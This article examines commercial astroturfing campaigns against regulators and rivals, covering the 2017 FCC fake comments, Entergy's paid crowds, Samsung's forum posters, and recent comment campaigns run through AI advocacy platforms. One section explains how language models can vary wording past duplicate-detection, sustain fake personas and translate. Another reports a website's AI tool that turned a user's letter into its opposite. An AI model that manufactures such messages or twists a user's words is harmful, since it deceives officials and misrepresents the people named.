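# Commercial influence operations that use language models against competitors and regulators

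## What is a commercial influence operation?

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. A commercial influence operation serves a private client's business interest, or comes from a firm that sells such campaigns for profit. The client pays for the campaign and stands to gain from it, while the operator, often an agency or contractor the client has hired, runs it day to day. The most familiar form is astroturfing, which makes a paid campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people.

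Companies run these campaigns against regulators and competitors. A campaign against a regulator tries to get a rule weakened, delayed or dropped, and it addresses a small group of officials who take messages through a formal channel. Campaigns against a competitor try to make customers, investors and journalists trust it less. The two often overlap, because a rule that costs one company money tends to help another.

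In a hypothetical example, a company called Ostrel makes gas water heaters. A federal agency proposes an efficiency standard that Ostrel's best-selling model fails and that the heat-pump models of its rival, Kelvane, already meet. Ostrel's managers want to stop the rule, and they would not mind if the public thought worse of heat pumps.

### Concealment is the test

Ostrel can oppose the rule openly. It can send lobbyists to the agency, buy advertisements under its own name, or email its customers and installers to explain what it stands to lose and ask them to write in, with a draft letter attached. None of this is an influence operation, even if the message is one-sided. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, calls lobbying a legitimate way to take part in public decisions. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024)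 lists manipulating officials "by hiding the origin of the influence" as an abuse.

A campaign is an influence operation if it conceals any of three things: its sponsor, the coordination behind it, or the identity of the people who seem to be speaking. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on abuse of its Claude models, defines the term more loosely, as an intent to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence", typically with the origin, sponsorship or coordination concealed. The stricter definition works better for commercial campaigns, because distortion alone would include a lot of ordinary advertising. If Ostrel exaggerates the price of heat pumps in an advertisement that carries its logo, that may be false advertising, but readers know who is making the claim. Ostrel would be running an influence operation if it paid for letters and passed them off as the unprompted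 work of pensioners, even if everything in the letters were accurate.

Officials draw a similar distinction. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC's Net Neutrality* (2021) quotes the New York Attorney General's description of astroturfing as "disguising an orchestrated, paid campaign as a grassroots effort". California law bars lobbyists and lobbying firms from attempting to create a "fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor", according to *AB 1736* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Senate Committee on Elections and Constitutional Amendments. The ban covers messages in the name of an invented person or of a real person who has not consented. The bill would extend it to the companies that employ the lobbyists.

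An operation can be deceptive without being unlawful. In a review of lobbying rules, the OECD found that only the Canadian and European Union registers required lobbyists to disclose their use of social media and other public relations campaigns. Elsewhere, a company could leave out this information without breaking registration rules.

A letter can be genuine even if the person who signs it borrowed the wording. Trade associations, unions and conservation groups give their members form letters, and the Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should not dismiss a comment for using a group's language, because what matters is that it communicates the individual's views. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* applies similar reasoning to fill-in-the-blank letters, which are not necessarily fraudulent if a real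 person chose the words and signed a true name. Comments under made-up names or misused identities are always fraudulent. The same reasoning applies to letters written with a language model, an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes and rewrites text on request. If an Ostrel customer asks one to turn an angry paragraph into a polite letter, then reads the result and signs it, the letter is still the customer's own.

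Some software is hard to classify. In August 2026, Rachel Antell visited the website of a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities, which offered to help Californians write to their attorney general about his lawsuit against Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. Antell typed a sentence thanking him for working to block the merger. According to Antell (2026), *I Typed 'Block the Merger.' AI Revised it to 'Drop Your Opposition.'*, the site's AI tool turned it into a letter asking for the opposite. This is one person's experience, and a badly built tool could produce such a letter as easily as one designed to deceive. But even if a real person signs and sends a letter like that, it fails the test unless they reread it and agree with it.

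Social media platforms use a narrower term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy for Facebook and Instagram reserves the label for sophisticated cases in which false identities are central and the operators work to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that they "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Meta has since dropped that condition, so the definition now fits fake customers complaining about Kelvane's heat pumps roughly as well as it fits fake voters. Letters that real people send through a website with a hidden sponsor would probably fall outside it because they involve no false accounts.

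### From the client to the signature

Suppose Ostrel chooses the covert route. Its head of government affairs hires a public affairs firm to show that households oppose the rule. Ostrel's managers know what they are paying for and what outcome they want, but they may know very little about how the letters are produced, and they have good reason not to ask.

The public affairs firm invents a group, Hot Water for All, gives it a website, and writes the talking points. Its staff know the client and the message and choose the suppliers, so they are in the best position to see the whole campaign. But they may see their suppliers' work only as a weekly count of letters delivered.

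The next participant is a software vendor whose advocacy platform recruits people and sends messages to officials in their names. The vendor's engineers know whether a model wrote the text and what each person saw before pressing "send", but they may know the customer only as Hot Water for All. A list broker supplies names, postal addresses and emails. The broker knows where the names came from and whether the people listed gave any consent, but may never have heard of the efficiency standard. A separate contractor runs two hundred social media accounts that it knows are fake, posing as homeowners with broken heat pumps.

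The last people in the chain are the citizens whose names appear on the letters. Some read the text and agreed with it. Others ticked a box while entering a prize draw. A few don't know that a letter about water heaters was sent in their name, and will find out only if a reporter calls them. In each case, the agency's staff see a name, an address and some text.

MediaPost reported that in the 2017 fight over net neutrality, a broadband trade group and three large companies funded a campaign whose lobbying firm contracted with lead generators, businesses that collect people's contact details for marketing. The New York Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", according to Fortune (2021). Clients pay partly for this distance from the work. Anthropic notes that hired operators give "plausible deniability" to whoever commissioned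 them. In one of its own cases, it traced a network of fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm who the agency's customers were.

Three findings need separate evidence, though news coverage often merges them: that a campaign was deceptive, that a language model wrote its text, and that a particular client paid for it. If a reporter calls fifty signatories of the Hot Water for All letters and forty have never heard of the group, that is strong evidence of deception. It is not evidence that a model wrote the letters, since a mail-merge template could have produced them, or that Ostrel paid for them, since other makers of gas heaters would also like the rule to fail. Similarly, proof that a model wrote every letter would not show whether the signatories had agreed to them. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on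 procedure, makes part of this distinction in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). It treats mass comments, computer-generated comments and falsely attributed comments as different problems that may occur in the same proceeding, and it states that mass participation is not in itself a fault.

### How agencies take comments

Many US federal rules go through a process called notice and comment. The agency publishes its proposal and invites anyone to submit "data, views, or arguments" by a deadline. It collects these public comments in an online docket, considers the relevant ones, and issues the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. If someone challenges the rule in court, the agency must show that it considered and answered every comment that raised a significant issue. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) assembled 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies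 between 2016 and 2026, of which 30.6 million went to the Federal Communications Commission.

According to the *Commenter's Checklist* on Regulations.gov, the government's main site for comments, the comment process "is not a vote" and a single well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters. Why, then, would Ostrel pay for thousands of letters?

Comment volume matters partly for political reasons. The same checklist says that public support or opposition "may help guide important public policies", and the Administrative Conference declined to take a position on what weight, if any, agencies should give the number of comments on one side. An official who already favours the client's view can cite the many supporting comments when critics complain. Fortune reported that in the net neutrality case, the industry's internal documents described the aim as giving the agency's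 chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for a repeal.

Large numbers of comments also take up staff time. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) cites an air-quality rule that drew 700,000 comments, and argues that such volumes already force agencies to triage. The Administrative Conference warned that large volumes of comments, if poorly managed, can contribute to delays in rulemaking. A company that profits from every month under the old standard benefits from delay even if the agency's experts never change their minds.

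None of this shows that manufactured comments work. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article based on a study for the Administrative Conference, concluded that such comments were not a crisis for the regulatory state and reported no known evidence of widespread substantive harm. But it drew on interviews with agency staff from 2020 and was published months before ChatGPT was released.

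### What a language model adds

Without a language model, the firm behind Hot Water for All can cheaply produce ten thousand letters by sending one letter ten thousand times or by rotating stock phrases through a template. Both methods leave obvious traces, and some agencies already use software that groups identical or nearly identical comments. In *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, Farrell and Schneier argued in 2021 that investigators had caught the net neutrality campaign because it was relatively crude, and that AI was making it possible to generate genuine-seeming comments at scale.

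A language model can make the same argument ten thousand times in different words, lengths and tones. This variety may affect how agencies interpret comments, as well as whether they detect the operation. When Spangher and colleagues matched comments to agency responses, they first grouped comments with nearly identical wording and treated each group as one. A thousand copies of a letter would form a single group under that method, but a thousand thorough paraphrases might not. An agency that sorts comments in a similar way could mistake one paid argument for a broad range of opinion.

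A language model can also invent personas, such as a retired plumber in Ohio and a landlord in Tucson, give each a history and a way of writing, and keep them consistent over months of posts. It can translate, so the operator of an English campaign can also reach Spanish-speaking households without hiring a Spanish speaker. Anthropic found that the French agency's network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the bylines of invented journalists, sometimes rewriting one source story in opposite political directions for different audiences. When someone asks the retired plumber which heat pump broke down, the model can answer in his voice within seconds, which prewritten posts could not do.

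A language model does not by itself supply aged accounts, real names or readers, and most of the content in Anthropic's cases drew little or no authentic engagement. When Spangher and colleagues asked models to comment on proposed rules, they found the comments broad and general, without the citations and lived experience that people bring. An advocacy platform can ask visitors for this missing material. The website in Antell's account suggested that visitors describe a time when they or someone close to them had lost a job.

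### How state operations differ

Much of what researchers know about influence operations comes from studying governments, whose campaigns differ from Ostrel's in motive, length and resources. Ostrel wants to stop one rule. Its campaign has a budget line and a natural end, the close of the comment period, after which its letters are much less useful. A state may want a population to distrust its own government or a foreign ally, and that goal has no set end date. One Russian operation in Anthropic's report worked through a radio station in the Central African Republic that the Wagner mercenary group had created and funded in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The operation was still broadcasting material daily when Anthropic removed the account behind it.

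Governments can also use institutions that private companies lack. The Iranian operations in the same report belonged to named state propaganda bodies with doctrine manuals and ministerial plans, and across all of Anthropic's cases, operations reached the most real people when state media distributed their content. A private client has to pay to reach an audience. It also has shareholders and can be taken to court, which gives it another reason to work through an agency.

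The categories overlap because the same operator can serve different kinds of client. Influence-as-a-service firms run deceptive campaigns for any client who pays, including companies, parties and governments. The French agency's sites backed different political sides, depending, Anthropic assessed, on who was paying. Its output on the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda looked like work for a customer with a stake in that war, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government was directing it. An investigator who finds that a private firm runs the accounts knows the operator is commercial, but still has to find out whether the client is a company, a politician or a state.

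## What had companies been caught doing before language models?

Companies were hiring firms to imitate public support long before software could write a passable letter. In 2009 a coal industry group hired a public affairs firm, and members of Congress then received forged letters opposing a climate bill, supposedly from women's groups, veterans and local leaders of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The sociologist Walker (2021), in *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality*, treats the episode as typical of an established industry in which many firms have done this kind of work for more than a generation. The largest job traced to that industry came in 2017.

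### The net neutrality comments of 2017

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging them for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted such rules in 2015. In 2017, under a new chairman, Ajit Pai, it proposed to repeal them and received more than 22 million public comments on the proposal.

In May 2021, after a long investigation, New York Attorney General Letitia James reported that nearly 18 million of the public comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about net neutrality in 2017 were fake, according to Law & Crime, a legal news site. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of them, using the names of real people who had not agreed to the comments.

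The rest of the fake comments came from outside the industry. A college student in California submitted 7.7 million in favour of keeping the rules, and a source that investigators could not identify submitted another 1.6 million on the same side, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The student made up names and addresses, while the industry's contractors used those of real people, some of them dead.

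The money, $4.2 million, came from Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and their trade groups. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote in an email that Pai should be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". Pai would not have got a large number from unpaid commenters. Jeff Kao, a data scientist who analysed the comments in 2017, estimated that 99.7% of those that were neither duplicates nor prewritten favoured keeping the rules.

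The lead generators that the campaign hired were supposed to find willing signatories, so the plan did not depend on fraud. About 80% of the comments were to come through co-registration, in which a website offers people a reward for their personal information and shows them other invitations alongside. The rewards ranged from discounted children's films to free trials of "male enhancement" products, and the invitation beside them asked people to join the campaign against net neutrality. The other 20% or so were to come from advertisements on other websites. Even if every firm had followed the plan, the FCC would have learned little from people who agreed to join the campaign while signing up for a reward.

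Nearly every lead generator failed to ask people for permission. Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments* reported that Fluent, the largest, was responsible for about 4.8 million of the comments, and that the attorney general's office found it "never asked a single person for their consent".

Another 1.5 million comments came through a longer chain of intermediaries. Broadband for America was working with the political strategist Ralph Reed, who brought in Media Bridge, a Virginia consultancy whose website advertised its skill at "overwhelming government agencies". Media Bridge then brought in LCX Digital, a small advertising agency in Southern California. LCX claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment. In fact it had copied about 1.4 million names from a stolen database dumped online in 2016, according to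 BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. Most of the other names came from a list LCX had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier.

The $4.2 million works out to about 50 cents for each of the 8.5 million comments. Several layers of intermediaries had to take a share of that, and what was left seems too little to have paid strangers for their considered opinions.

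### How investigators traced the comments

An early clue came in November 2017, when Kao showed that 1.3 million comments were variations on one block of text. The software behind them had swapped stock phrases, so that "individual citizens" in one comment became "people like me" in the next (Fortune, 2017). Kao's analysis established that somebody had generated the comments in bulk, but it did not identify who had done it.

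Reporters traced an operator through the FCC's own upload system. Expecting a large number of comments, the agency had let organisations submit them in bulk through a file-sharing account, and in many cases the records showed who had sent each file. A freelance journalist, Jason Prechtel, obtained the records first. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy*, published in 2019, describes how reporters then ran large samples of the commenters' email addresses through Have I Been Pwned, a website that shows whether an address has appeared in a known data breach. In one group of 1.9 million comments, 94% of the addresses appeared in a single breach, at a company called Modern Business Solutions. Media Bridge's founder, Shane Cory, had uploaded the whole group, which included the template comments that Kao had found.

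Media Bridge denied any fraud. It argued that a high match rate was a sign of valid data, since most Americans appear in some breached database. But the overlap was with one particular breach, and none of the other major uploaders had an overlap of more than 50% with it. When the reporters checked 100 of Media Bridge's comments at random, the details closely matched the stolen file, including a street address with underscores instead of spaces. Both the comments and the file also included a "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia.

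The remaining 6% had a different origin. About 100,000 people had supposedly commented in 2016 on a proposal about cable boxes, and 99.9% of those names and addresses reappeared a year later in Media Bridge's net neutrality uploads. Two real campaigns on different subjects would not share nearly all their supporters. Media Bridge also pointed out, correctly, that unlike many others it had submitted its comments without hiding its identity, which is a large part of why reporters could find it.

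Investigators needed legal powers to identify the client and trace the money. The New York Attorney General's office began investigating in 2017, and complained that the FCC gave "no substantive response" to its requests. In 2018 it subpoenaed 14 groups, most of which opposed net neutrality, though some were its best-known defenders, according to BuzzFeed News' *14 Groups Have Been Subpoenaed Over The Millions Of Anti-Net Neutrality Comments*. The office published its report in 2021, almost three and a half years after the FCC voted three to two for repeal on 14 December 2017. The report quotes the industry's emails and examines the contractors' supposed records of consent, neither of which was available from the public docket.

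### The contractors paid and the clients did not

Fluent and two other lead generators, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, settled with New York in 2021 for a total of $4.4 million, of which Fluent owed $3.7 million. They also had to change how they ran advocacy campaigns. Three more firms settled in 2023 for a total of $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). LCX and its principals agreed to pay $500,000 of that. Lead ID, which had also fabricated responses for 1.5 million people, agreed to pay $30,000.

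The broadband companies paid no penalty. The attorney general's office said that the campaign's organisers had ignored red flags, but it did not find that the companies had broken New York law, because it lacked evidence that they knew directly how contractors had produced the comments that the companies had ordered.

The same contractors also worked on other advocacy campaigns. The three firms that settled in 2021 had worked on more than 100 of them, and LCX fabricated responses used in about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal bureau that manages offshore energy.

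Fake letters from one of LCX's jobs were discovered within days because a recipient knew a supposed sender. In February 2018 South Carolina legislators received a wave of emails against bills that threatened the sale of Scana, an energy company, to its larger rival Dominion. Gary Simrill, the majority leader in the state House, noticed a form letter from a close friend he had seen that week. He phoned the friend, who said he had not sent it. None of Simrill's Republican colleagues could find a constituent who had actually written. The Consumer Energy Alliance, an industry group with Dominion among its members, had solicited the letters. A source told BuzzFeed News that the alliance had hired Media Bridge, which had again enlisted LCX. The alliance asked the state attorney general to investigate, said its own review had found "discrepancies" in its vendors' data, and stopped commissioning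 such letters.

### Paid supporters in New Orleans

Fake comments need only names. For a public hearing, a client has to find bodies.

In 2017 Entergy New Orleans, the city's electricity company, wanted the City Council to approve a gas power plant costing about $210 million. A consumer group, the Alliance for Affordable Energy, had been telling residents that the city's frequent power cuts came from ageing distribution lines, which a new plant would not fix. Entergy's chief executive, Charles Rice, told colleagues he would bring in the Hawthorn Group, a public relations firm, to start a campaign "against the alliance". Hawthorn had worked for the coal association in 2009, when a subcontractor sent the forged letters. The Lens' *Documents show Entergy, PR firm knew more about astroturfing campaign* (2018) reconstructs what happened next from thousands of pages that Entergy later gave the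 council.

Hawthorn first proposed a standing organisation of supporters for up to $663,000. Entergy settled for a crowd at a single hearing in October. Hawthorn's president, Suzanne Hammelman, warned that people would ask who the supporters were and who had brought them, and advised against doing it more than once. She then hired the crowd from Crowds on Demand, a Los Angeles company that supplies people for protests and meetings, and told the company that "the client CANNOT be disclosed". Its listed prices were $8,500 to $14,000 for 50 to 100 supporters and $6,500 for ten speakers. The recruits, some of them professional actors, got $60 to sit in the room in an orange T-shirt or $200 to deliver a prewritten speech. Entergy ordered a second crowd for a committee vote in February 2018 and paid about $55,000 for the two.

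Hammelman asked Adam Swart, who ran Crowds on Demand, how the recruits would answer if a reporter asked whether anyone was paying them. Swart replied that some clients preferred his people not to say anything untrue and others did not mind. Hammelman wrote back that they should "avoid saying 'no.'"

The scheme leaked on its first night. Danil Faust, a former candidate for the state legislature, saw a friend in an orange shirt, and the friend put a finger to his lips. The friend later told him about the money, and Faust posted about it on Twitter. Swart dismissed the posts because they had little traction, and he was right for several months. The council approved the plant six to one in March 2018. The Lens published the accounts of Faust's friend and two other recruits only after the vote, and the council ordered an investigation in May.

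Entergy then blamed Hawthorn, and Hawthorn blamed Crowds on Demand. Swart argued that people paid to turn up could still be real supporters. The documents contain no direct contact between Entergy's executives and Crowds on Demand, which helps Entergy's case. But they also show that Entergy's communications manager received three separate allegations of payment and asked for talking points before the final vote. As far as the emails show, she never asked Hawthorn whether the allegations were true.

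The investigators concluded that Entergy "knew or should have known" about the payments, according to the New Orleans City Council's *Council Announces $5M Fine and Penalty Procedure for Entergy* (2018). That standard is easier to meet than the direct knowledge New York looked for among the broadband companies. This time the client was penalized. The council, which regulates Entergy, fined it $5 million in February 2019. But in the same vote the council withdrew the proposals to rescind the plant's approval, which left Entergy free to build it, as The Lens' *Entergy fined $5 million, can move forward with new power plant* (2019) reported. The fine was about 90 times the cost of the crowds and a little over 2% of the cost of the plant.

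### Campaigns against competitors

Samsung's campaign in Taiwan lasted much longer than any of these. From 2007 to 2012, the public relations company OpenTide Taiwan hired people to post on a popular phone forum without disclosing that they were paid. They introduced Samsung's new products, answered complaints about the old ones and compared both with rival phones. The main target was HTC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Samsung employees also posted without saying who they worked for, according to Dawn's *Samsung fined in Taiwan for hiring critics to attack rival* (2013).

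The campaign became public in April 2013, when a website called TaiwanSamsungLeaks.org began publishing internal company documents, according to The Register's *Samsung swallows $340k fine for renting trolls to TRASH-TALK HTC phones* (2013). Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission then traced about 200 accounts, followed the payments from OpenTide to the writers, and got some of the writers to admit taking the money. OpenTide had been sending Samsung's local subsidiary weekly and monthly reports that counted the posts and proposed what future ones should say, according to Taipei Times (2013). The subsidiary therefore could not easily claim ignorance of the campaign. The commission fined the subsidiary NT$10 million (about $340,000), OpenTide NT$3 million and a subcontractor NT$50,000 for deceptive conduct. The commission's spokesman said it could not call the posts defamatory, because HTC had declined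 to respond to the claims in them.

Facebook ran two known campaigns without inventing customers. In 2011 it hired Burson-Marsteller, one of the world's largest public relations firms, to interest journalists in the privacy problems of Google's Social Circle service. The firm offered to help Christopher Soghoian, a graduate student who blogged about privacy, place an article in a leading news outlet. Soghoian asked who the client was, and when the firm refused to tell him, he put the emails online. Dan Lyons, a technology journalist, then worked out that the client was Facebook, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Smear campaign has Facebook's face red* (2011).

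Facebook denied authorising a smear campaign but conceded that it should have been open about its role. Burson-Marsteller said in its defence that the information was already public and that any journalist could check it. Olivarez-Giles (2011) printed that defence in full in *Burson-Marsteller says it shouldn't have pitched negative Google stories secretly for Facebook*. The defence may well be true, but it doesn't justify the campaign, because readers weigh a warning about Google differently when they know that Google's rival paid for it. Burson-Marsteller admitted that keeping the client secret was against its own policies and that it should have turned the job down. The only penalty seems to have been embarrassment.

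Eleven years later Facebook's parent company, Meta, hired Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, to work against TikTok. A Washington Post investigation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) also carried, drew on the firm's internal emails. The emails described a national media and lobbying effort to portray TikTok as a danger to American children. Targeted Victory contracted with dozens of smaller public relations firms, which helped place opinion articles and letters to the editor in regional newspapers. Some of this material promoted alarming stories about TikTok trends that had started on Facebook.

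Meta confirmed that it had hired Targeted Victory and said that all platforms should face scrutiny in line with their growth, according to Outlook India. The firm's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, said the Post had mischaracterised the work and that "key points are simply false", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Consulting Company Responds Over Facebook 'Smear' Report*. The identities of the client and operator are therefore undisputed, but the character of the campaign is contested. Neither company appears to have paid a fine.

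### Cheap text and loose talk

None of these operators spent much on writing. LCX's comments came from a template, and the rest of Media Bridge's uploads used a handful of prewritten statements. The student's millions of comments repeated a single sentence. In New Orleans, the money went to people who read out ready-made speeches. The campaigns lacked believable people, and most of the fraud happened when a contractor should have been recruiting them.

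The wording of a campaign rarely exposed it. Leaked files exposed Samsung and Targeted Victory. Burson-Marsteller was exposed when someone it had pitched to published its emails, Entergy when one of its hired supporters talked to a friend, and a campaign in South Carolina when a legislator made a phone call. Social media companies have caught some agencies themselves. In 2020 Facebook removed a network that it attributed to Rally Forge, a US consultancy, but according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown*, it began investigating after the Washington Post found teenagers posting comments from what looked like fake accounts.

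This record includes only campaigns that were exposed, so it probably overstates how often insiders talk. It would miss an agency with loyal staff and a careful client. Repetitive text mattered most to detection in the net neutrality docket. If LCX could have worded each comment differently, Kao would have had no template to find, but the upload records, stolen addresses and dead signatories would still have been there.

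## Has AI been used to manufacture public pressure on regulators?

Vendors now sell software that varies the wording of each message, which LCX's template did not do. CiviClick, an advocacy platform based in Washington, D.C., advertises software that "assembles unique messages from brief inputs", so that clients don't have to rely on repetitive form letters. Speak4 and Influent also offer AI tools. In 2025 and 2026, critics accused four campaigns that used these platforms of deceiving public officials in California and North Carolina.

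Only one of the four cases, a fight over a film studio merger, includes a letter shown to have been written by AI. In the other three, the operators used a vendor that sells AI tools, but that does not show they used the tools. Much of the news coverage missed this distinction. *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that comments on energy projects were "often generated with the help of automation tools and artificial intelligence", a description that covers everything from a mail merge to a language model.

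### The South Coast gas-appliance rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It spent nearly two years on two rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters towards electric models, because gas models emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The original version required all new furnaces and water heaters to be zero-emission by a fixed date. The district later replaced that requirement with sales targets for manufacturers, starting at 30% in 2027 and reaching 90% by 2036, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades*. The change cut the expected reduction in nitrogen oxides from 10 tons a day to 6. Manufacturers would also have paid a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that even the weaker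 version would have prevented about 2,500 premature deaths.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, organised an email campaign against the rules. He runs his own firm and is a partner at California Strategies, one of the state's largest lobbying firms. He described the campaign in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article published by Campaigns and Elections in August 2025. Klink said he needed "real emails from real voters very quickly", and that he chose CiviClick partly because it guaranteed results. Halfway through, the district amended the rules, and its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version. Klink ordered a second round of outreach, which he said produced three times as many emails as the first.

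CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that outreach to over half a million people in the company's database produced more than 20,000 messages in total. That is roughly one message for every 25 people contacted. In the article, Klink said that one of the rules covered air conditioners and that the rules would force new buildings to go all-electric. The version before the board covered furnaces and water heaters, and still let people buy gas models. If the outreach described the rules as Klink did, it misled people.

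Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. On 6 June 2025 the board voted 7–5 against the rules and sent them back to a committee. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", but the board was also under other pressure. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, by Klink's count, and a federal prosecutor had warned that his office would challenge any penalty on gas appliances in court. The Los Angeles Times reported the local opposition and the prosecutor's warning in February 2026, in the investigation that first tied the emails to CiviClick. The investigation also ran in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

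District staff had been suspicious of the emails for some time. One thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Several others came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, although a platform might send genuine letters that way too. When the district wrote to 172 of the supposed senders, only five replied. Two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. Nichols, a former head of California's Air Resources Board, correctly wrote in *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* that a majority of respondents had disowned the comments, but that majority was three people. The replies show that some letters were sent without the named sender's knowledge, but there are too few replies to tell whether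 this happened three times or thousands of times.

CiviClick did not respond to the Los Angeles Times before the investigation appeared, but Clevinger later told the newspaper and Takemura that the campaign had not used AI. He confirmed that his company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Government Technology's headline called the comments AI-generated, but the article said that AI's role was unclear. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district did not conclude that AI had written the emails.

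Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. Clevinger had given some reason for doubt in the sponsored article, where he boasted that his platform had sent "personalized 1-to-1 messages" while most platforms push standardised form letters. But messages can be varied or personalised without a language model. The template behind the 2017 net neutrality comments varied its wording without one, and a web form can paste in a sentence that the sender typed.

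CiviClick maintains that real people send the messages. Its profile on the software directory Product Hunt, *CiviClick AI*, describes campaign pages where "real constituents" read about a policy and enter their own contact details. Klink said the campaign had made it easy for residents to "voice their concerns directly to board members". Neither account explains why three people knew nothing of the letters sent in their names. An ordinary web form can't verify that people are entering their own names, so false names could get into the system even if the vendor's staff behaved properly.

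The client remains unnamed. Klink did not answer the Los Angeles Times' questions about who paid for the campaign or how much it cost. Clevinger said that Klink "raised the money", which suggests more than one contributor. Critics have pointed to Sempra, a client of California Strategies, because its subsidiary Southern California Gas publicly opposed the rules. But California Strategies has more than 100 clients and Klink also has his own firm, so this connection is only a lead for investigators so far.

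Environmental groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud. As of mid-March 2026, neither had opened a formal investigation. Twenty-two state and local elected officials made a similar request to Bonta and four district attorneys, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. A state senator introduced SB 1159, which would let agencies ignore AI-generated comments. If Clevinger is telling the truth, that provision would not have applied to the South Coast emails.

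### Forged signatures

The most serious allegation in the South Coast case is that someone signed letters with the names of people who had not agreed to them. This does not require AI. LCX did it in 2017 with a stolen list and a template.

A similar allegation surfaced further north in March 2026. The Bay Area Air District was considering how to carry out its rule on gas water heaters, which would eventually phase them out in 2.8 million homes. Its board members had received emails demanding studies of the economic effects of the district's regulations. The Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group, obtained 85 of them through a public records request. The emails had come through Speak4. When the San Francisco Chronicle looked into them, at least 10 of the people named said they had not sent them. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities*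 quotes one of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, from the Chronicle's story as saying "This was forged" and "I never wrote the letter."

Ten out of 85 is much stronger evidence than three out of 20,000, and it is a minimum, because people who weren't reached had no chance to deny anything. The Sierra Club also noted that the emails went privately to board members. They were not in the public record of comments, so the forgeries might have stayed hidden without the records request.

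The Common Sense Coalition, the group behind the emails, says its campaign did not use AI. The Los Angeles Times corrected Nichols' column, which had originally said that it did, but kept "AI campaigns" in the headline. The coalition's denial does not explain why ten people disowned the emails.

Accounts of what happened to the rule differ. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that in the spring the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year, and the campaign's backers claimed victory. After a board meeting on 13 May, Evergreen Action, a climate group that supports the rule, also declared a win in *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026), because the board had decided to "move forward".

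Williams, an Oklahoma energy company, wanted to add 24 miles of gas pipe alongside its existing Transco line. Local governments have little or no say over such projects, but developers and opponents both collect local governments' endorsements to show to the federal regulator. Soraghan (2025) reported in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* that, from early July 2025, the commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, received between 1,000 and 1,500 nearly identical emails in favour of the project, including one from "sexdemon@mocospace.com". The recipients discovered a problem with the emails by replying to them.

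Dan Besse, a Democratic commissioner, and Don Martin, the board's Republican chairman, wrote back to some of the senders. Martin said they "didn't know who Transco was" and wanted to know why he was emailing them. Besse found it unusual that nobody thanked him for answering, and the few people who did respond all said they had not sent anything, according to Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025). Martin complained to a Williams representative, and the emails stopped that day. The board later voted unanimously for a resolution against the project. The resolution cited safety, environmental damage and electricity prices, but both men said the emails had damaged trust in the company.

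A Williams spokesperson said that residents had sent the messages themselves from a web page, had been able to check the drafts, and might have forgotten doing so. Mike Atchie, who handles the company's community relations, told the commissioners that Williams had asked unnamed "groups" to contact them. Besse asked whether the senders had agreed to this particular message. Atchie replied that they had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure, meeting reliable energy needs".

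If Atchie was right, somebody treated people's general interest in reliable energy as permission to sign their names to letters about a specific pipeline. The operator may have sincerely believed it had consent, but the commissioners were still reading opinions that the named people did not know had been attributed to them.

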